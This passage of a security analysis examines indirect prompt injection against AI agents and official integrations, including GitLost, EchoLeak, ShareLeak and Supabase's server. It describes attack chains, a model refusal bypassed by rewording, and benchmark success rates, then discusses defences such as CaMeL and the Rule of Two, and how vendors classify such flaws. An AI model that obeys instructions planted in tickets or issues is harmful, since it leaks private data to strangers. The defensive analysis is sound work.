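| Read-only agent | Direct changes to GitHub | None, since the workflow was allowed to post a reply |
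| Safe outputs | Type, number and some content of changes | None, since the owner had allowed comments |
| The model's refusal | Obeying suspicious requests | Failed after rewording |
| Threat detection | Injection attempts, secrets and malicious code | Missed the leak, if it was running |
| The token's permissions | Which repositories the agent can read | None, since the token covered the private repository |

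The model was supposed to refuse a request like Noma's, but it didn't. The threat-detection scan looks for injection attempts, so it had some chance of catching the attack, but it also uses AI and may make similar mistakes.

Safe outputs worked as designed but did not catch GitLost, because an ordinary README contains no password to remove and one comment was within the limit. GitHub's 2025 scan for secrets would also miss private text that contains no secrets. To catch GitLost, the software would have had to detect that part of the comment came from a private repository. GitHub said in March that it would add controls based on whether content is public or private.

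GitHub also keeps detailed logs of the agent's tool calls and network traffic. An organisation could use them to help find out which other files the agent had read, though they wouldn't have stopped the comment.

### A misconfigured workflow or an unsafe design

Expert Insights blames the workflow's broad permissions as well as the weak guardrail, and describes the agent as misconfigured. The case for this is strong, because GitHub Actions' default token can't read the organisation's other private repositories, so somebody has to supply a broader one. With the default token, GitHub would have refused to give Noma's agent the private README. In its security guidance, GitHub recommends granting only the permissions a task needs.

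But an organisation could have a sensible reason to grant more access. For example, a company might publish its app's code but keep its server's code private. If a user reports that the app keeps logging them out and the fault is in the server, an agent that can read only the public code may search for hours in the wrong place. The company might deliberately let the agent read both repositories and reply to the user, which creates the combination that Noma exploited.

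Critics of the design also argue that no one can separate the issue from the agent's instructions. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a Hacker News user, mcv, who says that the fix for SQL injection can't work here because an agent's users intend their input as an instruction. This fits Noma's workflow, which was meant to answer issues, including ordinary questions such as one about a README.

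It follows that GitHub can't rely on the model to reject such questions, but it may still be able to keep the answers from becoming public. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive also quoted by InfoQ, advises companies to treat private code that an agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public". That is about right for Noma's workflow, but too pessimistic for an agent that can write only to a private repository.

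Noma's workflow was misconfigured, but GitHub was in a good position to catch the mistake because its compiler processed the trigger and the permitted replies together, in one workflow, before the agent ran. The compiler might not be able to determine exactly which repositories a token covers. But it could detect that the owner had replaced the default token in a workflow that strangers can trigger and that replies in public, and require explicit confirmation.

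GitHub could also limit the agent's access according to who wrote the issue. The model can't verify from the text whether the author is a vice-president of sales, but GitHub has a record of which account posted the issue and what that account can read. If the agent had only the author's access, a stranger could read only public files through it. This is David C's rule for confused deputies. It is easier to apply when each run starts with one person's issue, though comments by other people would complicate it.

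### What GitHub changed

Noma suggested that GitHub add a note to its documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub hadn't added the note when Levi spoke to The Register in early July, and it didn't answer the newspaper's questions.

There is no good evidence that GitHub added Noma's warning to its security documentation. Later that month, Aident AI's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* described that documentation as treating a token's scope as a security boundary. But GitHub had already written in March that access tokens determine what the parts of a workflow can affect, so the later description isn't evidence of a change.

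The October release brought more substantial protections. It added enclaves meant to prevent leaks in workflows that use several repositories, according to coverage cited by Rojas. Such leaks are the right problem to address after GitLost, but Rojas doesn't explain how the enclaves work or report any test of them against Noma's attack.

Owners can also require a person to review the agent's proposed changes before a job applies them. At the company with the private server, the agent could investigate the logout fault overnight and leave its proposed reply for an employee to review in the morning. The employee would judge one finished comment instead of answering a prompt for every file the agent opened, which should cause less approval fatigue.

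Noma recommends limiting what agents can disclose publicly, and the company could do this with two workflows and no reviewer. One would answer strangers in public and read only public code. The other would read the server's code and post its findings in a private repository. The company would lose some convenience, because an employee would still have to tell the user what had gone wrong.

GitHub's protections don't cover workflows that give the agent direct permission to write, or custom jobs that owners add, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). An agent with direct permission to comment doesn't have to submit its text to safe outputs first, so it might post a comment before a reviewer sees it.

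## Whether newer models and safer designs remove the weakness

Few of the disclosures include how often an attack works. Model developers have measured this, and their newest models resist ready-made attacks far better than their 2025 models did. But some of the newest models still fail most of the time against an attacker that has practised on the same test.

### Tests with ready-made attacks

Developers publish such figures in system cards, their reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes a test by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Gray Swan selected 1,804 competition attacks that had worked on several models and used them in 37 scenarios where an agent wrote code, called tools or operated a computer through its screen. The attacks were meant to cause serious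 harm, such as a leak of private data or an unintended payment.

A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the rate was 4.8% for the earlier Claude Opus 5, 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and between 24% and 53% for most other companies' models. In the tool-use scenarios, which are closest to an agent answering tickets or querying a database, Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%.

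The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an attack success rate of 4.7% for one attempt on a Gray Swan benchmark against Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. This is a large improvement on the earlier figure, but the attacks have changed since then, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

The 2026 benchmark also leaves out models that contestants had targeted, because models do worse against attacks tailored to them. That makes the comparison fairer, but the scores measure only how well a model resists attacks developed on other models. Besides, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their filters for injected text, while other companies' public versions may have had them.

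In OpenAI's own tests in August 2026, instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool results succeeded in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts against the three GPT-5.6 models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. One of the three, Sol, failed in about 0.05% of attempts when the attacker typed to it directly. It was therefore about 75 times as likely to fail when the attack came through a tool, as an attack hidden in a ticket would. TechRepublic rightly warns that these are shares of test attempts and don't give the probability of a real breach.

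A new model can also get better at resisting some attacks and worse at resisting others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model got worse at resisting hostile text that staff paste in. When an employee copies a ticket into the chat, the text is labeled as a user's message, so the model loses even the weak hint that a tool-result label provides.

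Supabase had good reason to test its server with weak models, because users may also not know which model reads the ticket. For example, Anthropic's cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 can do parts of a coding job for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's best models against attackers who adapted, but did worse than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark.

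Some benchmarks that use MCP servers give much higher success rates, but for a different attack. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) cites MCPTox, which tested 20 agents with 45 real servers and found success rates of up to 72.8%. MCPTox puts the hostile instructions in a tool's description. In an official integration the vendor writes that description, so the 72.8% figure doesn't measure how often an agent will obey instructions in a customer's ticket. An older benchmark, InjecAgent, does cover indirect prompt injection in its 1,054 test cases, but it wasn't designed for MCP.

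*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) uses a language model to look for injection weaknesses in the tool descriptions of official servers, including Sentry's. The method could help a company decide which servers to inspect first, but it doesn't measure how often an agent follows malicious instructions in a ticket.

### Tests in which the attacker learns

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, reported in October 2025 that defences which had looked strong against fixed attacks mostly failed once attackers adapted to them. According to SecurityWeek, Google DeepMind's results from that year show that training reduced one adaptive attack's success rate in an email scenario from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

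Anthropic now runs adaptive tests as well. For coding and computer use it relies on Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves by trial and error. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on newer ones. The browser test reused attacks that had been effective against the older Claude Opus 4.7. These are the results for Fable 5.1:

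| Test | Scenarios | Attempts at each | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios breached with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 40 | 200 | 9.26% | 31 | 2.05% | 18 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 | 200 | 56.87% | 38 | 12.80% | 36 |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.07% | 2 | 0.07% | 2 |
| Browser use | 110 | 10 | 2.64% | 10 | 0% | 0 |

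The safeguards are probes that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

The two coding rows use the same scenarios, but Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The change was even larger for Opus 5, whose failure rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. With probes, the rate was 18.21%, and the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. A customer who saw only the 2.68% figure would have badly overestimated the model's safety.

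Another safeguard makes Fable 5.1's result hard to interpret. A classifier passes requests that look as if they might involve hacking to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

That suggests Fable 5.1 is much harder to hijack than its predecessor, though the classifier didn't divide the requests at random and may have passed on the most effective attacks. Either way, users get the combined system, and a safeguard against people misusing the model for hacking seems to have made the agent easier for strangers to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

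Anthropic describes the coding test as deliberately permissive, since a real attacker rarely knows the exact deployment and risks detection with each attempt. This argument is fair for a company's private support desk but weaker for a workflow in a public GitHub repository, because an attacker can copy the workflow and practise on it.

None of the 1,100 browser attempts succeeded with safeguards on, but nobody had developed those attacks to get past the safeguards. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 1,100 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.27% at the 95% confidence level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

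A model's resistance to attack can vary greatly with the setting. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attacker had a 78.6% chance of success by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. By September, Anthropic's newer model resisted attacks very well in computer use but much worse in coding. Both the models and the attackers had changed, so customers can't conclude from either result which kind of work is inherently safer.

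### Many attempts at a low rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes the 1% success rate of an adaptive attacker in Anthropic's tests as a meaningful risk that remains unsolved. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

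Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so the attempts don't all have to target one victim. On Gray Swan's benchmark, single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. At that rate, a thousand independent attempts again give a 63% chance of at least one theft.

Real attempts are not independent, however, and the formula can be badly wrong:

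| Test | Success rate for one attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1, coding with probes, first attacker | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% (18 of 40 scenarios) |

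The formula predicts too many breaches here because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If nine of ten companies have agents that never follow an attacker's instructions, and the tenth company's agent follows them 10% of the time, the average rate is 1%. When the attacker tries each company 100 times, the formula applied to that average predicts about six breaches. The actual result would almost certainly be one breach, at the tenth company.

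The average therefore exaggerates the danger for the other nine companies. The tenth is in far more danger than a 1% rate suggests, and it can't learn this from a published average.

The formula can also predict too few breaches, because an attacker may learn from each failure. Simakov got a reworded ticket past Cursor after it refused the first, and Levi tried several variations before GitLost worked. But a company that notices a series of strange tickets may block the attacker before one succeeds. The calculation shows that 1% is not negligible, but it is a poor forecast for any particular company.

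### CaMeL: the plan comes before the ticket

If a model sometimes follows a stranger's instructions, the software around it has to prevent leaks. CaMeL, which Supabase recommended to customers who run their whole system, does this by fixing the agent's plan before any ticket can influence it. Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google and ETH Zurich, published it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

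The design uses two models and an ordinary program. The first model, the planner, receives the user's request and a list of tools, but never what the tools return. It writes its plan as a short piece of code. The second model, the quarantined reader, can read untrusted text but has no tools. The program, an interpreter, runs the plan line by line. It records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

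Suppose a support worker at the bicycle-hire company asks such an agent to answer the booking question in ticket 12, in which Vic also asks for a copy of the token table.

1. The planner sees only the support worker's request. It writes a plan to fetch the ticket, extract a booking number, look up that booking, draft an answer and post it in ticket 12.
2. The interpreter fetches Vic's message and marks it as coming from Vic. It doesn't show the planner the text.
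3. The quarantined reader reads the whole message, including the request for the tokens. It can return only a booking number, and no step in the plan opens the token table.
4. Suppose Vic has also asked for Ana's booking, and the reader returns her booking number instead of his. The interpreter looks up that booking and marks the result as visible only to Ana and the staff.
5. The reader drafts an answer that includes Ana's details. The draft inherits the restriction on her booking.
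6. Before posting, the interpreter checks who can read ticket 12. Vic can, and he isn't allowed to see Ana's booking, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the support worker.

The tokens were safe because no step in the plan used them. Ana's booking was at greater risk because the plan included looking up a booking, and only the last check protected it. The design that tptacek proposed for Supabase also separates the reader from the tools, but it doesn't record who may see which data.

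In General Analysis's demonstration, the developer asked only to see recent tickets. A CaMeL plan for that request would fetch and display the tickets, with no step that writes to the database. Vic's text would appear on the developer's screen without triggering any further action.

Someone has to write a correct rule for the last check. As with a ban on public writes, this would be easier for Atlassian than for Supabase, whose customers would have to either describe who may see which rows or replace `execute_sql` with narrower tools.

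CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. Vic could get the reader to draft a reply saying that the company owes him a refund. No private data would leak, but the company might face a dispute if the agent posted the reply without review.

Some tasks don't fit the design because the right steps depend on text the planner can't read. When the owner of the Pac-Man game asked Claude to address the issues, a planner that couldn't read them wouldn't have known whether to repair a ghost or add a level. Debenedetti and colleagues found the same problem with requests to do whatever an email asked. The owner could read the issues first and then give a specific instruction, but reading them was part of the work they wanted to delegate.

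In tests, CaMeL made an agent moderately less capable and more expensive to run. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without defences. It also typically used nearly three times as many tokens. These figures come from 2025 models, and newer ones may write better plans. But AgentDojo's tasks are short, so I expect a larger drop in task completion in open-ended coding.

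### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta published a simpler rule in October 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. It lists three properties of an agent:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent working without supervision should have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, Meta calls for human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check.

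The rule resembles Willison's trifecta, but C covers any change, including ones that send nothing out. The rule therefore fits the Heroku attack better than the trifecta does, because the agent in that attack gave away an app.

A maintainer who uses GitHub's server can already follow the rule in several ways:

| Property given up | How to do it on GitHub | What the maintainer loses |
|---|---|---|
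| A | Lockdown mode, if no other source brings in outsiders' text | Help with bug reports from players |
| B | A token without private repositories, security alerts or advisories | Work that needs private code or alerts |
| C | Read-only mode, with no other tool that can send data | Proposed fixes and replies |

A public game loses the least by giving up B. The choice is harder for a support desk, because its agent has to read customers' messages, look up their records and reply. The rule then relies on human approval, which brings the problem of approval fatigue.

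Willison welcomed the rule but objected that two properties can be enough to cause harm. An agent that reads hostile text and can make changes might do damage without access to private data, for example by filling a public project with spam. The rule can reduce the worst risks, but it does not guarantee that every pair of properties is safe.

Starting a new session doesn't always remove A, either. If one agent summarises Vic's ticket and another reads the summary the next day, the summary may still contain Vic's instructions. The company would have to treat the summary as untrusted too.

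### What vendors have adopted

No vendor of an official integration appears to have adopted CaMeL by late 2026. A company that makes only a tool server couldn't adopt it alone, because the client controls what the model reads and when the model plans.

GitHub and Microsoft have come closest. The labels on GitHub's server and the experimental rules in Copilot CLI resemble CaMeL's last check, but the model still reads the issue before deciding what to do. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which PYMNTS describes as preventing indirect prompt injection by controlling how information flows.

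GitHub's Agentic Workflows hold back an agent's reply until other software has checked it. But the agent reads a stranger's issue before it plans, so the issue can still influence which files it opens.

The Rule of Two is easier to adopt, and some products satisfy it by default. Cockroach Labs' read-only default removes property C as long as the client has no other way to send data. GitHub's server and Supabase's plain server address have no such default, so the customer has to choose which property to give up.

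## Product vulnerability or inherent agent behaviour

If a customer keeps all of those properties and a stranger steals its data, the vendor can say that its server worked correctly. Many researchers would call this a vulnerability in the vendor's product. The disagreement is partly about the word "vulnerability", but the choice of word influences whether companies warn their customers, pay the researcher or change anything.

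### Whose rules the attacker broke

Supabase argued in September 2025 that the problem is inherent, calling it "a property of how LLMs interact with tools". The server carries out calls that the customer's credential allows, and it can't detect that the instruction behind a call came from a stranger's ticket. Supabase can't release an update that stops another company's model from following instructions in text, and a server that refused every risky call would often block calls that customers wanted. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a commentary on GitLost, likewise stresses that the agent did only what it was authorised to do.

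The case for a product vulnerability starts with the fact that the stranger read data nobody had allowed him to read, through software whose tools and default settings the vendor had chosen. Atlassian could also expect agents to read strangers' tickets, because it sells the portal where outsiders file them and advertises its tool server for summarising work and creating issues. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes the reasoning behind this view, which is that if a command leaks sensitive data, it makes no difference whether the attacker injected it into a database query or a language model.

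Both sides can agree on what happened and still disagree about whose rules the attacker broke. Invariant's agent stayed within its token's permissions when it published the owner's salary, because the token allowed it to read private repositories and write to public ones. But people make a repository private so that strangers can't read it, and publishing the salary let strangers read part of one.

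The argument about patches is also weaker than it seems. GitHub can't make a model ignore a hostile issue, but its server can withhold the issue from the model, as it does in lockdown mode.

### What counts as a vulnerability in the CVE list

The CVE list gives each publicly known vulnerability a common identifier, so that vendors' notices and customers' scanners can use the same one. Approved organisations assign the identifiers, including many software companies that do so for their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

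The word "implicit" means researchers don't need to find a written promise that an agent won't publish private files. Assigners can't refuse an identifier solely because a product uses AI, and they should assign one whether or not a fix exists. A vendor therefore can't justify leaving a leak off the list just by saying that no patch would fix the model.

Other rules help vendors. Getting past "inherently imperfect" detection doesn't normally count as a vulnerability. For example, if Microsoft's classifier blocks the emails from Zenity's 2025 demonstration but a reworded email gets through, that alone isn't a new vulnerability. But a specific mistake in building the protection can count, such as the mishandled domain endings in Salesforce's address filter.

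Defaults are harder to classify. In January 2025 the CVE Board (2025), which approves the rules, still listed a vote on insecure defaults as a future topic. Assigners should now treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it lets an attacker exploit the product directly. They may exempt a well-documented, widely known default, and they should normally not count documented changes by an authorised user as vulnerabilities.

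These rules lead to different results for attacks that look alike. In the GitHub demonstration, the owner had supplied the broad token, and the client asked for approval of each tool call by default, so the case for a CVE is weak. The case is stronger for Supabase's plain server address, because a developer who copies it from the README gets an agent that can write to every project in the account. An assigner might still exempt it because of Supabase's warnings elsewhere. That creates an odd incentive, since a vendor that thoroughly documents a dangerous default can argue that it falls outside the definition.

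PipeLeak may have the best claim of the three. Salesforce made human confirmation of outgoing email optional, then turned it on by default after Capsule's report. Under the rules, assigners should accept that a vulnerability exists when a vendor changes a default to address one, though Salesforce could say the change was only a precaution. Rule changes don't apply to existing records, but PipeLeak had none when VentureBeat reported it, so somebody could presumably still request one. If the responsible assigner refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme has to decide whether a publicly disclosed weakness is a vulnerability.

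A CVE for a model would make little sense. In October 2025 the CVE Board discussed a draft guide from its AI working group, which emphasised that most problems arise in the applications that use models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE for one model would usually only restate that all models are open to a known kind of attack. NVIDIA makes models, so it benefits if the blame falls on other software. But it also makes some of that software, including Triton, a program for running models whose own bugs have received CVEs. The argument is sound for prompt injection, because a record that Claude sometimes follows instructions in tickets wouldn't identify which product to update.

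The rules on shared components lead to a similar result. If a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product, and a secure way to use that other product exists, each insecure product should get its own CVE. Giving an agent a token with narrow permissions, or no way to send data out, is a reasonably secure way to use a fallible model. So a vendor that blames the model hasn't shown that its own product is free of vulnerabilities.

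### Command injection, with or without commands

A second catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts vulnerabilities by type of mistake. Microsoft filed ShareLeak under CWE-77, command injection, which means failing to neutralise special elements in a command. A narrower category for prompt injection, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, had existed since November 2024. It covers products that build a prompt in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directions. Microsoft's broader choice was still valid because CWE-1427 is a subcategory of CWE-77.

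ShareLeak fits the definition of command injection better than most of these attacks. Capsule said that Copilot Studio had joined the form comment directly to the agent's instructions, and the comment imitated a system message. Software could at least have marked or removed the fake system message. In the GitHub demonstration, the issue text was a polite request in ordinary sentences, with no special elements to neutralise.

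CWE-1427 doesn't settle such cases either. In its usage note, MITRE warns that a different category might be needed when a prompt draws on third-party sources that the product shouldn't have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Nearly every attack on an official integration fits that description. The warning is sensible, because the mistake may lie in what the agent could access after reading the third-party text.

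MITRE is less convincing on remedies. It rates cleaning the input as highly effective, and one of its examples accepts only text in the format of a CWE number. That works for a field with a fixed format, but a support ticket has to accept ordinary language. In another example, MITRE writes that extra instructions to the model significantly reduce the risk. Supabase's warnings around query results are a similar measure. David C advises caution about blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword them endlessly.

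GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a public database's page on the category CWE-1427, listed only 19 vulnerabilities in August 2026. This count is a poor measure of how common the problem is, because the people who classify vulnerabilities can choose other categories, as Microsoft did. One of the 19 is in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where prompt injection could bypass the step that asks for consent before running a command. Amazon's software was supposed to enforce that step, so the bypass was a defect in the product even if models will always be easy to mislead.

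GitLab accepted prompt injection as a vulnerability before Invariant published its GitHub attack. GitLab's CVE-2024-3303, published in February 2025 and also listed on GCVE, covers an attack that used prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. It affected versions of GitLab that customers could install themselves, so the record could list which version to upgrade to.

### EchoLeak as a precedent

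Microsoft extended this practice to a service that it runs itself. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files, and in June 2025 Microsoft disclosed and fixed an attack on it called EchoLeak. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its identifier as CVE-2025-32711 and its severity as 9.3 out of 10. The attack, found by the company Aim Security, went as follows:

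1. The attacker sends an email whose instructions appear to address the recipient, which gets them past Microsoft's injection classifier.
2. The employee asks Copilot about a subject mentioned in the email, and Copilot reads the instructions (U).
3. Copilot finds private data in the employee's email or files (P).
4. Copilot puts the data in the address of an image, using a style of link that Microsoft's link filter missed.
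5. The browser requests the image through a Microsoft Teams address that the image policy trusted, and Teams passes the request to the attacker's site (W).

Microsoft described EchoLeak as AI command injection, said that nobody had exploited it and told customers they didn't need to act. EchoLeak therefore set a precedent for giving a CVE to a prompt injection in a hosted service. It is a weaker precedent for the GitHub attack, because EchoLeak also relied on gaps in the link filter and image policy, which Microsoft could close without changing how the model reads email.

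ShareLeak is a stronger precedent because Microsoft assigned it a CVE even though the agent sent the data through an Outlook action it was allowed to use. Microsoft tagged the record as covering a service that only the vendor hosts, and rated the attack's complexity as low and the loss of confidentiality as high. These ratings describe the attack's conditions and damage, so a customer can't use them to judge how often the model would follow the attacker's instructions.

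Capsule's other attack, PipeLeak, was very similar, but Salesforce called the method "configuration-specific". PipeLeak did need an employee to ask about the lead, and Salesforce customers could have required confirmation. Even so, the vendors' different responses suggest that whether an attack is called a product vulnerability depends heavily on the vendor's policy.

OpenAI's policy on assigning CVEs (2025) would exclude most of these attacks. OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVEs for problems on its own servers, never does so for misconfigurations, and treats model behaviour such as jailbreaks as outside the policy. If ChatGPT had a flaw like EchoLeak, the flaw would probably get no CVE, even if OpenAI fixed it quickly.

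According to TecnetOne, Microsoft also rejected four reports about Copilot from the engineer John Russell because they didn't meet its criteria for vulnerabilities. One described using prompt injection to reveal Copilot's system prompt, its standing instructions. If those instructions contain no secrets, revealing them doesn't give the attacker access to a customer's data, so rejecting that report is consistent with accepting EchoLeak.

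### How vendors have responded

Vendors have handled the main disclosures in very different ways:

| Main response | Case | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | EchoLeak and ShareLeak (Microsoft) | Fixed them and published records |
| CVE | Shared-server bug in lockdown mode (GitHub) | Released a corrected version |
| Public alert and fix | ForcedLeak (Salesforce) | Corrected its list of image sites and added an address filter |
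| Unexplained fix | Zenity's email attack on Copilot Studio (Microsoft) | Paid $8,000 |
| Bounty only | Comment and Control (Anthropic, Google and GitHub) | Paid between $100 and $1,337, with no CVE or public advisory |
| Documentation and warnings | General Analysis's attack (Supabase) | Warned users and models, and later offered limited tokens |
| Documentation only | GitLost (GitHub) | Reportedly updated its documentation |
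| Called configuration | PipeLeak (Salesforce) | Later required confirmation of email by default |
| Called the customer's choice | Cato's ticket attack (Atlassian) | Advised minimal access and approval |
| No public answer found | Invariant's attack (GitHub) | Later added optional controls |
| No answer after a case number | PromptArmor's attack on Rovo (Atlassian) | No fix confirmed by 8 August 2026 |

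The GitLost entry rests on Kiteworks, which doesn't say what GitHub changed in its documentation.

GitHub appears in the table four times, with a different response each time. Its only CVE there is for the lockdown bug, which a short program can demonstrate without a language model. The other attacks depended on a model following the attacker's instructions, and GitHub treated them less formally. This is understandable, because an engineer can rerun the short program to check whether a fix worked, but a model that resists an attack ten times may still follow it on the eleventh.

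Piao and colleagues found similar reasoning in the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors, collected up to August 2025. Only 18% of the policies mentioned AI risks. Fourteen mentioned prompt injection, and ten of these accepted reports about it. Of the vendors that excluded some kind of AI problem, eight cited too little demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected and five said they couldn't reproduce such problems reliably. GitHub wrote that it would "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off".

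That last reason can be sincere, but it leaves out who bears the risk. GitHub gains users by making its agent easy to set up, but its customers are the ones harmed if the agent leaks their private code.

### Obedience, authority and broken boundaries

Each incident is easier to judge if we separate the model's obedience from the authority behind the agent and from any failure of a limit that software was supposed to enforce. The model followed the attacker's text in every case below, so the table compares only authority and enforcement:

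| Incident | Authority the agent used | Defect in an enforced boundary |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, May 2025 | A token for public and private repositories | None shown |
| Supabase, July 2025 | A role exempt from row-level security | None shown |
| Cato's ticket attack | The support engineer's permissions | None shown |
| EchoLeak | The employee's access to email and files | Gaps in the link filter and image policy |
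| ForcedLeak | The employee's access to leads | An expired domain on the list of allowed image sites |
| ShareLeak | Customer lists and an Outlook action | Arguably, form text joined to the agent's instructions |
| PipeLeak | Lead records and an email tool | None shown |
| SalesBleed | A record-search tool | Errors in the address filter |
| PromptArmor's attack on Rovo | The user's access to Jira and Confluence | Link-opening still active with web search off |
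| GitLost | A token that covered a private repository | None shown |

Neither "product vulnerability" nor "inherent agent behaviour" fully describes ForcedLeak or Rovo. Salesforce kept a list of trusted domains to prevent data from being sent to other sites, but an outsider could buy one of the domains on it. That was a flaw in the product, but fixing it didn't stop the agent from following instructions submitted through web forms.

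The attack on Rovo steals the same tickets whether a company has web search on or off, but that setting can determine whether the attack counts as a product vulnerability or inherent agent behaviour. If web search is off, the administrator has reason to believe that Rovo can't contact the public web, so the link-opening tool breaks a limit the customer relied on. If it is on, Rovo opens the link as its settings allow.

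A broad token is a different problem. GitHub's server enforced the token's limits in the May demonstration, but the owner had set them wider than the task required. We should judge whether that is a customer's misconfiguration or a vendor's bad default by what choices the customer had. GitHub already offered tokens for single repositories, though some people who contribute to other people's projects couldn't use them. Before October 2026, Supabase's customers couldn't connect an agent with a limited token, so it would be unfair to blame them for using a broad one.

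No single party is responsible when an agent obeys instructions planted in the text it reads. The model developer trained the model, the client maker put the ticket into its context, and the vendor delivered the text. Sometimes the customer's wording contributes, as when the owner of the Pac-Man repository asked Claude to address issues filed by strangers. The model developer can make such obedience rarer, but nobody has a patch that reliably stops it.

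A few attacks, such as RovoBlast, depend much less on a model mistaking data for commands, because a link puts the attacker's request where the user's question would normally go. Microsoft fixed CVE-2026-42824, which allowed a similar attack on Copilot. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports that this attack also used a timing error in how the page displayed HTML. Microsoft again called the vulnerability command injection and, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, rated it critical. Almost everyone would call the flaws behind these attacks product vulnerabilities.

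At the other extreme, the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations involved no known defect in a boundary. The owner's combination of agent, token and tools can fairly be called vulnerable, even though, as Invariant Labs acknowledged, GitHub's server code had no flaw. But the CVE list names products, and one customer's combination of them doesn't fit easily into it.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

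NVIDIA argues by analogy with SQL injection that the application is at fault. When an attacker extracts data through a badly written web form, the database runs the query as designed, but the application should not have given a stranger access to raw queries. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts text from a ticket is working as designed, and the product around it should limit the consequences of its output.

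The comparison fits Supabase especially well. Its `execute_sql` tool runs any query the agent writes, so an outsider who steers the agent gets nearly direct access to the database.

The comparison with SQL injection fails on the remedy, because a language model has no equivalent of the separation between commands and data that stops SQL injection. A vendor that had read only NVIDIA's account might look for a missing line of code, add a filter and consider the problem fixed.

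In replies to a Hacker News post by the Supabase engineer gregnr, the commenter TeMPOraL argued that separating code from data is always artificial. He imagined someone typing up a printed page who finds on it a plea to call for help because people are trapped in a laboratory. A sensible person would stop typing and call. In his view, an assistant general enough to be useful must sometimes act on what it reads, so this behaviour is a feature.

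Another commenter, ethbr1, replied with the example of the telephone network. People once got free long-distance calls by whistling tones into the phone, which worked because the network carried its control signals on the same line as the voices. Engineers stopped this by moving the signals to a separate channel. But vidarh objected that this kind of separation gets harder as the system reading the message becomes more capable, because a capable reader can be persuaded to make an exception.

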